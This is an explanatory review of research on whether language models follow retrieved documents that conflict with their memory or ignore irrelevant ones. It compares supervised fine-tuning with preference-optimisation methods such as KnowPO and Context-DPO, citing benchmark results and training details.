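# Preference optimisation for following conflicting retrieved evidence, compared with supervised fine-tuning

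## Why do language models ignore or misuse retrieved evidence?

A large language model can answer a question from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), or from the text in its prompt, which may include documents that a search system has just retrieved. When the two disagree, models often handle the conflict badly. They sometimes repeat what they learned in training even though a document gives a newer answer, and sometimes take an answer from a document that is irrelevant to the question. Researchers have tried to correct both errors with further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question, one to prefer and one to avoid, so the model also learns from examples of mistakes. Whether the answers to avoid are worth including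 depends on what mistakes models make, how often they make them and how researchers count them.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Its system split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the chunks whose vectors matched it best. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then took the question and each chunk as input and produced an answer, with better-matching chunks given more weight. RAG is attractive because people can inspect and replace the documents. Lewis and colleagues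 updated the information available to their system by swapping in a different index, without retraining.

The generator still has knowledge stored in its weights, though. On Natural Questions, a standard question set for such systems, it answered 11.8 percent of questions correctly when no retrieved chunk contained the answer. This knowledge is useful when the search finds no answer, but it can cause errors when a document contains one answer and the weights encode another. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. That probability depends on both the weights and the prompt, and no built-in rule gives either one priority. An instruction such as "answer only from the passage" is also part of the prompt, so it changes the probabilities but does not guarantee that the model will follow the passage.

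### Two kinds of context and two kinds of error

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a preference-training method of the same name. Its example is the question of who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election. Without retrieved documents, a model whose training data ended before July 2024 will say Joe Biden. This is its memory answer (often called the "parametric answer" in papers).

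The context is the set of retrieved documents that go into the prompt with the question. For example, it might report that Biden has left the race, that Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, and that Mark Kelly is among the contenders for running mate. The context answer, the one the documents support, is then Harris. This is a conflicting context because the context answer differs from the memory answer. A passage about 1968, when Lyndon Johnson withdrew and Hubert Humphrey became the nominee, would be an irrelevant context because it shares a topic with the question but cannot answer it.

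Contextual ignorance means answering from memory when the context supplies a different answer. Contextual overinclusion means taking an answer from a part of the context that does not answer the question, and it can happen with either kind of context.

| | Passage on Harris (conflicting) | Passage on 1968 (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Desired answer | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden |
| Contextual ignorance | Joe Biden | does not arise |
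| Contextual overinclusion | Mark Kelly | Hubert Humphrey |

The "Joe Biden" at the top right is out of date, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as correct because the model has nothing better to go on when the documents are no help. Their scheme requires only that the memory answer and the context answer differ, not that either be true.

### Why curing one error can worsen the other

To get both columns right, a model has to judge whether a passage answers the question. If it judges poorly, a new prompt or a round of training may change only how readily it takes answers from the context in general. The model will then say both Harris and Humphrey more often, or both less often.

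Zhang and colleagues measure adherence, the share of conflicting-context questions on which the model gives the context answer, and noise robustness, the share of irrelevant-context questions on which it keeps its memory answer. When they prompted Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, to stick to its documents, adherence rose from 43.5 to 53.7 percent on questions built from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, while noise robustness fell from 9.8 to 8.6 percent. On RGB, a Chinese-language set, adherence rose from 65.0 to 79.5 percent and noise robustness fell from 24.0 to 19.5 percent.

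The trade-off is common but not universal. On a third dataset, KNOT, the same prompt improved both scores. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for the trade-off from an experiment that kept the training method fixed and changed only the mix of preference pairs. As they raised the proportion of pairs that penalise ignoring the context, relative to pairs that penalise using irrelevant context, adherence went up and noise robustness went down.

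Much stronger models also make both errors, relying on memory when told to use the passage and on the passage when told to use memory. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the same facts under different instructions. When told to answer only from the passage, the model scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its memory with an implausible claim than if the passage agreed with it. When told to answer only from memory, with the passage still present as a distraction, it scored 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. Adding explanations that supported the passage's claims helped when the task called for the passage and hurt when it called for memory.

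### Early studies

The first experiments used much smaller models than today's, and their results are out of date, but their test designs are still in use. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In a passage on the American declaration of war in 1917, for example, they replaced Germany with Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

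Longpre and colleagues ran this test on models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Among the answers that gave either the old name or the new one, they measured the share that gave the old name. For questions that appeared in the training data, or whose answers did, this share rose from under 15 percent in the smallest model to at least 50 percent in the largest.

They also found that training on less relevant passages made models rely more on memory, as one would expect, since a model that has to produce the right answer even when the passage is useless learns to ignore the passage. Training on passages that always contained the answer largely removed the problem, as did adding substituted passages to the training set.

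A passage with one name swapped reads oddly, however, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this oddness caused much of the resistance. In one of their substituted sentences, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. They then had ChatGPT write whole passages from scratch in support of a false answer. When the context contained two such passages and none supporting the memory answer, ChatGPT kept its memory answer in only 3.7 percent of the cases where it gave either that answer or the false one, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9 percent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which tries to reconcile the literature, also attributes the difference between the 2021 and 2023 results to the quality of the evidence.

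Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to choose the answer from its memory when any retrieved passage supported it, which they call confirmation bias. It chose that answer 65.4 percent of the time with one passage for each side, and half the time with two passages against it and one in favour.

Xie and colleagues also tested contexts with nothing relevant in them. Given a single irrelevant passage, Llama2-7B produced an irrelevant answer 92.4 percent of the time, a clear case of contextual overinclusion. ChatGPT mostly expressed uncertainty, which Xie and colleagues regard as the right response because no evidence supports any answer. Under KnowPO's definition of noise robustness, that response would count as a failure because the model did not keep its memory answer. A model can therefore score low on noise robustness because it is cautious, as well as because irrelevant text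 misleads it.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) then showed in *ClashEval* that a model's resistance to a document can depend on how far the document's answer has been altered. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and altered the answer in each supporting document by graded amounts. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted the correct document and one altered to read 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg.

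Across the datasets, models adopted a document's figure less often the further it was from the answer they gave from memory, and the more probability they had assigned to that answer. These tendencies gave little protection against wrong documents. GPT-4o took the document's answer 60.8 percent of the time when its own answer from memory was right and the document was wrong. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so 31.3 percent of the time.

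### What current models do

In the most recent measurement, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on multiple-choice questions that all five had answered correctly from memory. They then gave the models a document arguing for a wrong option. The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose documents make openly absurd claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their original answers most often.

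Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. Models that pointed out the conflict were much more likely to keep their answer from memory. For current models given a single plausible document, accepting false claims therefore looks like a bigger worry than ignoring the document.

Some of the older findings have held up. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, by placing a false statement about a country's capital before a question about that capital. Larger models relied more on memory, as in 2021, though families differed a good deal. Replacing the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) raised the probability of the answer given in the context in every model, by a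 median of 0.19, which agrees with the 2023 result.

Any single score for reliance on memory warrants caution, because a benchmark with one fixed phrasing may measure the phrasing as much as the model. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that opened with "Of course" changed reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It raised reliance on memory by about 21 points in Ministral-3's Instruct models and lowered it by about 13 points in Qwen3.

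### The ConFiQA measures

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, the other central work on preference training for this problem, use a different set of measures. They test models on ConFiQA, a benchmark of questions whose contexts contain planted false facts, and report four figures:

- The context-answer rate, P_c, is the share of responses that match the context answer. A response does not count if it negates that answer or also gives the original one.
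- The memory-answer rate, P_o, is the share of responses that match the real-world answer.
- The reluctance ratio, M_R, is the memory-answer rate as a share of the two together: M_R = P_o / (P_c + P_o). It descends from the ratio that Longpre and colleagues used.
- Exact match, EM, is the share of responses that match the context answer exactly, with no other words around it.

On ConFiQA's simplest questions, Llama2-7B gave the context answer 61.5 percent of the time and the memory answer 25.6 percent. Its reluctance ratio, the memory answer's share of those two rates combined, is 25.6 divided by 87.1, or 29.4 percent. The ratio leaves out the remaining 12.9 percent of responses, which matched neither answer. It is therefore of little use for comparing methods without the context-answer rate. A model that gives each answer 45 percent of the time has a reluctance ratio of 50 percent, and so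 does a model that gives each answer 10 percent of the time, although the second mostly gives neither.

ConFiQA differs from KnowPO's tests in two further ways. First, Zhang and colleagues start by asking each model for its own memory answer, whereas Bi and colleagues take the real-world fact as the memory answer and choose well-known people and places so that models are likely to know it. Second, ConFiQA has no purely irrelevant contexts, so a training method that made a model copy from any passage could score well on it despite making the model less robust to noise.

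Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare for a similar reason. On ConFiQA's simplest questions, GPT-4o gave the context answer only 12.1 percent of the time, and its reluctance ratio of 82.5 percent was the worst of the eight models tested. Bi and colleagues concluded that more advanced models were becoming less faithful to their context. But in ClashEval, GPT-4o accepted wrong documents 60.8 percent of the time. The choice of facts probably explains part of the gap. ConFiQA draws on the most-visited Wikipedia pages, which models probably remember well, while ClashEval includes obscure questions, such as which year's census counted 35 people in an Iranian village.

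### A faithful answer can be false

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the source, even if the source is false. Many faithfulness tests deliberately use false documents, because if the document and the model's memory both contained the true answer, nobody could tell which one the model had used. A high score on these tests can therefore mean that a model reliably repeats falsehoods.

Researchers often have one language model mark another's answers against a key, and the grader can also mistake a faithful answer for a wrong one when the passage itself is wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that said most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended motor oil. The tested model repeated this accurately, and its answer agreed with the key, but GPT-4o, acting as grader, marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples that people also marked, Cohen's kappa,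 which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79 between the grader and the human markers and 0.90 among the human markers.

The stakes can be higher in real use. One question in Luo and colleagues' study concerns a young man with a stab wound to the chest, whose symptoms call for pericardiocentesis, the draining of fluid from the sac around the heart. The supplied document contains a referenced argument for thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. In one version, the user wants help updating an emergency department's trauma protocol with this document. A fully faithful response would write the wrong procedure into the protocol. A more careful response would give the document's recommendation and warn that it appears to be mistaken. Under a scoring rule like ConFiQA's, which excludes responses that also give the original answer, the careful response would receive no credit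 if it also named pericardiocentesis.

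## What does supervised fine-tuning teach a model about its context?

The most direct way to correct both errors is to write the answer the model should give in each kind of context and train on those answers. Researchers tried this two years before KnowPO and Context-DPO, and it worked well on the conflicts they trained for. But most supervised fine-tuning is meant more broadly to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and it can leave the model less likely to follow a document than it was partway through training.

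### The supervised loss

SFT needs a prompt and a target answer. The model assigns a probability to each token of the target, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L(θ) = − Σₖ log P_θ(tₖ | q, c, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, q for the question, c for the context and tₖ for the k-th token of the target answer. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all examples. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the loss for examples that come with a document and drops c for those that do not. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, so the model is not trained to predict the document itself.

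For the question about the 2024 Democratic candidate, if we treat "Harris" as a single token, the loss is about 3.0 when the model gives it a probability of 0.05 and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The model gives each token a raw score before it produces probabilities. The gradient (the direction and size of the correction) on the target token's score has size 1 − P, where P is the target's probability, so it is 0.95 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Examples that the model already gets right therefore have little influence on training.

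The SFT loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the target, not on whether that probability comes from the passage or from memory. If the passage supports the target "Harris" but the model remembers "Biden", using the passage lowers the loss. If the passage and memory agree, using either lowers it. SFT therefore teaches a model to use its context only to the extent that the training examples require it. Unlike preference training, SFT also doesn't specify an answer to avoid, so "Biden" loses probability only because "Harris" gains it.

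### Knowledge Aware Fine-Tuning

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, built training examples that do make the context necessary. Their method, Knowledge Aware Fine-Tuning (KAFT), puts a relevant context above the model's memory, and memory above an irrelevant context. If M is the original model and M′ the fine-tuned one, the aim is

- M′(c + q) = a, the answer in the context, when the context contains one;
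- M′(c + q) = M(q), the memory answer, when it does not.

Nothing in the prompt tells the model which case it faces. It has to judge that for itself, and each target ends with a label that records the judgement. For the question of where Warsaw Pact officials met in 1991 to dissolve the alliance, the scheme looks like this:

| Context | Target answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage, naming Hungary | Hungary | from context |
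| Same passage with Hungary changed to Russia | Russia | from context |
| Passage that does not answer the question | Memory answer | irrelevant context |
| None | Memory answer | empty context |

To get plausible false answers, Li and colleagues prompted T5 XXL, a Google language model, with a few rounds of a game that involves writing fake answers. They then replaced every occurrence of the true answer in the passage with a false one. Some irrelevant passages came at random from other questions, while others were harder because they shared the question's topic without answering it. To find out what each model would answer from memory, they asked it the questions without any passage, so every model needed its own training set. Going by the mixing weights they list, only about one training example in twenty contained a planted false answer.

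The KAFT experiments used two T5 models and three sizes of PaLM, a later Google family, the largest with 540 billion parameters. They measured adherence (called "controllability" in the paper) on questions that all five models could answer correctly from memory. The main comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning for question answering, in which the target is the true answer whether or not the passage contains it. KAFT gave the largest PaLM 24 times the adherence that ordinary fine-tuning did, with similar accuracy on normal passages. It was also the only fine-tuning method that consistently beat the original models on adherence.

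On irrelevant passages, KAFT did six times as well as ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6 times as well as the original PaLM. But the test was easier than KnowPO's test of noise robustness, because the model only had to avoid copying its answer from the passage. When a KAFT model was asked how British art had survived in Normandy and given a passage about Norman art in Britain, it answered "In museums". That counts as a success, although the model may have guessed.

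Training for adherence and training for robustness interfered with each other very little. Removing the planted-answer examples reduced adherence and removing the irrelevant passages reduced robustness, but adding the planted answers reduced robustness only slightly. The models also did not learn the planted answers as facts. Without a passage, the largest PaLM gave the planted answer to 0.7 percent of the altered training questions after KAFT, compared with 0.6 percent before.

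Part of the gain came from removing examples whose passages do not support the target. Longpre and colleagues had found that such examples teach a model to rely on memory. In training without planted answers, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM had an adherence of 15 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Using memory answers as the targets for irrelevant passages and filtering the passages more strictly raised this to 33 percent. Then dropping TriviaQA, a dataset whose passages come from a search system and often do not support the answer, raised it to 52 percent.

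KAFT is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to handle conflicts. But Li and colleagues created both the training and test conflicts by swapping one answer for another, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of conflict.

### How reliance on context rises and then falls

Most models go through instruction tuning rather than anything like KAFT. Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad collection of requests and good responses. Some of the requests come with a document, a table or a list, so one would expect the training to make models better at using the context they are given.

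Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that supervised fine-tuning at first makes a model follow its context more closely, but that this effect doesn't last. They trained Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three widely used instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two epochs, or passes through the data, and tested during training how well the models followed their context. One test set contained 500 biographies of real people with details changed, and another had 400 questions about invented world events. A third gave instructions that conflicted with a famous phrase, such as to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

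As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, its adherence to the context rose from 30 to 60 percent, then fell to around 35 percent. On the invented events, it rose from 40 to almost 90 percent before falling. The same pattern appeared with all three models and all three datasets, even when the prompt told the model to put the context first. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension kept rising, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the fall. Adherence often peaked well before the end of the first epoch, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

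The fall is measured from a peak in the middle of training. Further training undid most of the improvement, but at 35 percent, Llama2-7B still followed its context slightly more than it had before instruction tuning.

### Why the fall happens

Goyal and colleagues used Llama2-7B and Alpaca to rule out two simple explanations for the fall in adherence to context during fine-tuning. The first was that the model had memorised facts that contradicted the test passages. They removed every training example that named a country or a capital, then tested the model on false capitals, and adherence still fell. The second was that too few training examples came with a context. They trained only on those that did, around 30 percent of Alpaca, and adherence still fell. It also fell when they trained on SQuAD, in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

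The effect of fine-tuning depended on whether the model needed the context to answer the training examples. A model can say which country Lionel Messi plays for without reading a supplied overview of his career, but it needs a supplied table of scores to name the top five players in it. Goyal and colleagues call examples of the second kind "context-critical". To find them, they measured how well the model predicted each target with the context removed, and discarded the 25 percent that it predicted best. With those examples removed, adherence to the context barely fell during training on Alpaca and did not fall during training on SQuAD.

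This adds to Li and colleagues' result, in which the harmful examples had passages that did not support the target. Here the passages do support the target, and the examples are harmful because the model's memory supports it as well.

To explain the timing, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer (the standard design of language model) with a single layer. Its input has three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The scores for the next token are a weighted sum,

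scores = α_c v(c) + α_s v(s) + α_r v(r),

where v(·) is what each token contributes towards the possible answers and α is the attention, or weight, that the model gives it. The contribution from "Bangkok" is the context's answer. The contribution from "Thailand" holds whatever the model remembers about the country. Training moves attention between the two, in two phases:

1. At the start, the context-critical examples have a high loss, because memory is of no help with them. They dominate the gradient and push attention towards the context.
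2. Once the model has learned to read the context, their loss is low and so is their gradient. The remaining pressure comes mostly from examples whose answers the model remembers. For these the subject predicts the answer better than the context does, so they push attention back towards the subject.

When a passage contradicts the trained model's stored knowledge, for example by stating that Chiang Mai is the capital of Thailand, the share of probability on the passage's answer is highest after the first phase of training and lower after the second. Training examples that require recall without any context shift the model's attention further towards the subject.

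The proof covers two steps of training under simplifying assumptions, including that the two kinds of example appear in suitable proportions. Attention to the context also rose and fell during training in the real Llama2-7B, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in behaviour. The filtering experiment is the stronger evidence because removing the supposed cause largely removed the effect.

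### Models before and after instruction tuning

Instruction fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of its context even when nothing in the prompt contradicts the model's memory. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models to retrieve it. They compared eight open models with their instruction-tuned versions, and most made more errors after tuning. The errors largely disappeared when they removed the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. This suggests that the tuned models could still find the sentence but were less likely to do so when the template was present.

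With the template, the models attended less to the user's text and more to the assistant's. The effect was sometimes small. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recovered 92.1 percent of the key words with the template and 95.8 percent without it. Forcing more attention onto the user's text reversed some of the loss, but slightly lowered the score on a test that also required arithmetic. Adding a special marker to the training requests that depended most on their context, and using it later whenever the context mattered, worked better. It improved results on context-dependent tasks without harming general ability.

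*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts directly and found much larger differences. It compared three small open models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt contained a false claim, either as one sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a short passage with supporting detail, such as Messi having been drafted into the NBA. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

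| Model | Bare sentence: before tuning | Bare sentence: after | Passage: before tuning | Passage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare assertion but hardly more resistant to a passage. Retrieved documents are usually more like the passage, so the large drop in accepting bare assertions probably matters less for retrieval than it seems to. The drop may not be a fault either, since Pandere and colleagues consider it right to reject an unsupported falsehood. Some of the drop also came from models that gave neither answer.

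They also examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Before and after tuning, largely the same heads determined whether a model followed the context or its memory, but with different strengths. Switching off the five heads most responsible for following the context cut the rate at which the untuned Gemma followed it by 83 percentage points. This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that tuning preserves a model's ability to read the context but changes how readily the model uses it.

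These comparisons cannot show that SFT alone is responsible, because the developers of all three models also used preference training or reinforcement learning after SFT, as Meta did for the Llama-2 chat models that Wang and colleagues tested. The direction of the effect also varies. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that untuned models usually followed contradictory contexts at least as much as their tuned versions did, but that the tuned Qwen3-8B followed them about 18 points more than the untuned one. Fouilhé and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for the Qwen3 family. The effect seems to depend on the training recipe, and instruction tuning does not always make a model ignore its documents.

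### Does supervised training on conflicts fail?

Papers that propose new training methods often cite the rise and fall of adherence as a weakness of SFT, but this conflates two claims. The first is that general instruction tuning weakens the use of context, which the evidence supports for some models and some kinds of conflict. The second is that SFT fails even when its training data consist of conflicts with the right answers. Goyal and colleagues' main experiments do not test the second claim, because they used general training data. Their explanation suggests that SFT on conflicts would work, since the model cannot answer those examples correctly from memory.

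Adding conflict data to the fine-tuning set had mixed results. The added passages had swapped names, like those Longpre and colleagues devised. An addition equal to 10 percent of Alpaca clearly improved adherence on the altered biographies, which resemble the added passages. An addition of 1 percent to TULU did little, and adherence kept declining. Neither addition helped with the famous phrases. The larger addition also reduced accuracy on SQuAD, whose passages are true, from 76 to 62 percent. The model therefore learned to handle the kind of conflict in its supervised examples, but this did not carry over to a different kind.

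Their other remedy was to train only the weights that control attention, leaving unchanged those likely to store new facts. This improved adherence on the invented events but not on the biographies or the phrases, and it could lower scores on standard tests. Filtering out examples that the model could answer from memory worked best, but it also lowered those scores. Such filtering is hard with many instruction datasets because they do not separate the context from the request.

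Lee and colleagues report results more favourable to SFT. They trained two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for three epochs, one on examples with relevant documents and one on examples without, then tested both with documents in the prompt. The versions trained with documents scored 5.5 points higher on average across 11 datasets. On NQ-Conflict, whose passages contradict well-known facts, Llama 2 scored 75.1 percent when trained with documents and 54.1 percent when trained without, and the other two models gained 11.6 and 12.8 points. A document received more attention than any other part of the input for 60.6 percent of the words that Llama 3.1 generated, up from 23.6 percent. The models were not tracked during training, so adherence may still have peaked earlier and then fallen, but the versions trained with documents kept a large advantage.

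The versions trained with documents had that advantage, but they were worse at answering from memory when the prompt contained no documents. Lee and colleagues then trained models on false facts, with and without supporting documents. The models trained with documents learned fewer of the falsehoods and kept more of their earlier knowledge, much as KAFT's models did. For a single model, a roughly equal mix of examples with and without documents gave the best balance. Using two models, one for questions that came with a document and one for questions that didn't, worked better still.

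*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also treats supervised conflict data as a remedy, citing Goyal and colleagues' finding as a reason to add examples from ConFiQA to its own fine-tuning data. Such training may weaken other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful to the context but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9 percent. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop.

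The best argument that SFT struggles with conflicts comes from *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Xue and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on their own training examples, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Across ten datasets, the models consistently failed about 15 percent of them even after training had converged. The researchers identified conflict with knowledge from the original training as one of five causes. But they were studying how to get new facts into the weights, whereas a model that follows a conflicting document only has to read the new fact from the prompt.

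## How are preference pairs built from conflicting and irrelevant contexts?

The effect of preference training depends heavily on which answers researchers choose to reject. If the rejected answers always come from the model's memory, training will push the model towards its documents even when they are useless. KnowPO and Context-DPO both use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the chosen answer in each pair over the rejected one. But they build their pairs very differently, and only KnowPO includes irrelevant contexts.

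### Finding two answers that disagree

Zhang and colleagues take KnowPO's questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Human annotators have marked whether each passage answers its question, which makes it easy to find passages that share a question's topic but do not answer it.

The first step is to ask the model each question without any documents. The prompt includes the article's title and instructs the model to answer directly, without analysis, or to say "I don't know" if it is unsure. The reply is used as the memory answer, so each model needs its own training set, as with KAFT. One reply to one wording is only a rough measure of what a model remembers, though letting it abstain should remove some guesses.

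The next step is to find an answer that conflicts with the memory answer. If the model was wrong, the true answer from SQuAD can be used. Zhang and colleagues also prompt GPT-4 with ten examples to invent a false answer to each question. The examples include Lyon as the capital of France and Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. The invented answers have to be plausible, since a model could learn to spot absurd ones without learning anything about documents in general.

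An invented answer can conflict with the memory answer whether the memory answer is right or wrong, but the correct answer can conflict with it only when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for requiring one answer to be right and the other wrong, because this makes the data harder to filter and leaves out conflicts between two wrong answers. The drawback of their approach is that many of the answers the model learns to prefer are false.

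### Assembling the documents

Every KnowPO context contains four documents in random order. At most one of them answers the question.

| Documents in the context | Conflicting context | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1 | 0 |
| Same topic, but does not answer it | 1 | 2 |
| Different topic | 2 | 2 |

If the conflicting answer is true, Zhang and colleagues use the document that contains it without changes. If GPT-4 invented the answer, they replace every occurrence of the true answer in the document with the invented one. Irrelevant documents on other topics are easy to dismiss, but those on the same topic are harder because their topic alone doesn't show that they are unhelpful.

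Conflicting and irrelevant contexts each contain two documents on the question's topic, so a model can't tell the two kinds of context apart by how much of the text is on topic. It has to judge whether any document answers the question, which is what KnowPO is meant to train.

The contexts are still simpler than real search results because at most one document answers the question, so the documents disagree only with the model's memory and never with each other. The invented answers also rely on the name-swapping that Longpre and colleagues used, which may produce the odd-sounding passages that Xie and colleagues objected to. The unchanged documents avoid this problem. The training set has 11,000 examples with a conflicting context and 7,700 with an irrelevant one.

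### Writing the chosen and rejected answers

The chosen answer comes from the context when the context conflicts with the model's memory, and from memory when the context is irrelevant. The rejected answers make one of two errors, either ignoring the conflicting context (contextual ignorance) or using the irrelevant context (contextual overinclusion).

Zhang and colleagues represent ignorance with the answer that the model gave without documents. To represent overinclusion, they prompt GPT-4 to pick a word from the context as an alternative answer. The word must be the right type of answer to the question, be as reasonable as possible, and differ from the conflicting answer.

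This produces three types of pair, which the table shows for the question about the 2024 Democratic candidate. The names in the left-hand column are descriptive labels.

| Type of pair | Context | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance pair | Harris replaces Biden as presumed nominee | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden |
| Wrong-detail pair | Harris replaces Biden as presumed nominee | Kamala Harris | Mark Kelly |
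| Irrelevant-context pair | Humphrey replaces Johnson in 1968 | Joe Biden | Hubert Humphrey |

The answers in the training data are longer than these names. Answers that draw on the documents begin "Based on supplemental knowledge and my own understanding", while those that draw on memory begin "Supplemental knowledge does not answer this question, but based on my knowledge". The two answers in an ignorance pair or an irrelevant-context pair therefore differ from the first word, and the model has to state a judgement about the documents before it names anyone. KAFT's targets also included such a judgement, but at the end, where it could no longer affect the answer.

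In a wrong-detail pair, both answers begin the same way and differ only in the name they give. The pair trains the model to find the right fact in the documents, but not to decide whether to use them.

Some rejected answers are more realistic than others. "Joe Biden" is the answer the model gave without documents, so it might well make that mistake again. GPT-4 generated "Mark Kelly" and "Hubert Humphrey" as answers a model might wrongly take from the text. If the model would never have produced "Mark Kelly", training it to avoid that answer achieves little.

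The instructions to GPT-4 also have a small gap, because they rule out the conflicting answer but not the memory answer. Since the passage about Harris mentions Biden, GPT-4 could pick "Joe Biden" as the word taken from the context. With an irrelevant context, the pair's chosen and rejected answers would then name the same person.

Before preference training, the model goes through SFT on the same kinds of context. The prompt instructs it to use the supplied knowledge, to rely on its own expertise if that knowledge is irrelevant, and to say "I don't know" if it is unsure. The prompt doesn't specify which kind of context the model has been given.

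### Why a fixed preference cannot satisfy both kinds of pair

In KnowPO's data, "Joe Biden" is the rejected answer in the ignorance pair, where the passage is about Harris, and the preferred answer in the irrelevant-context pair, where the passage is about 1968. A model gets the first pair wrong if it always favours its memory, and the second if it always favours its documents.

DPO's loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Before training, m is 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

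Suppose that training could change only one thing, a general leaning b towards answers from documents, with negative values of b meaning a leaning towards memory. The margin would then be b on every ignorance pair and −b on every irrelevant-context pair. With equal numbers of each, the average loss is

½ [log(1 + e^(−b)) + log(1 + e^b)].

This is smallest when b = 0, where it equals 0.69, so the leaning does not reduce the loss. To reduce it, the model has to respond differently to the two kinds of context. Wrong-detail pairs don't affect the calculation, because both of their answers come from the documents.

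The reversal follows from Zhang and colleagues' view that a model given useless documents should keep its answer from memory, whether or not that answer is true. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) instead trains for truth, so it prefers the same correct answer over the same wrong one in four different contexts.

### Matching the lengths of the answers

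Zhang and colleagues found that in their first version of the data, the chosen answer was often long and well formed, while the rejected one was short. Models trained with DPO on such pairs can learn to prefer longer answers, because length alone often distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote all the answers in the standard wording described above, so that chosen and rejected answers had about the same average length.

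The two answers in a pair are only approximately equal in length, because the opening that introduces a memory answer is four words longer than the one that introduces a context answer. This makes the rejected answer slightly longer in an ignorance pair and the chosen answer slightly longer in an irrelevant-context pair. With equal numbers of the two types, these differences cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models without the rewriting to test its effect. With Baichuan2-7B on SQuAD 2.0, adherence fell from 80.64 to 54.45 percent, while noise robustness rose from 38.77 to 43.45 percent. The pattern was the same for both models on all three test sets, as the following table shows.

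| Model | Test set | Change in adherence without matched lengths (points) | Change in noise robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | SQuAD 2.0 | −26.2 | +4.7 |
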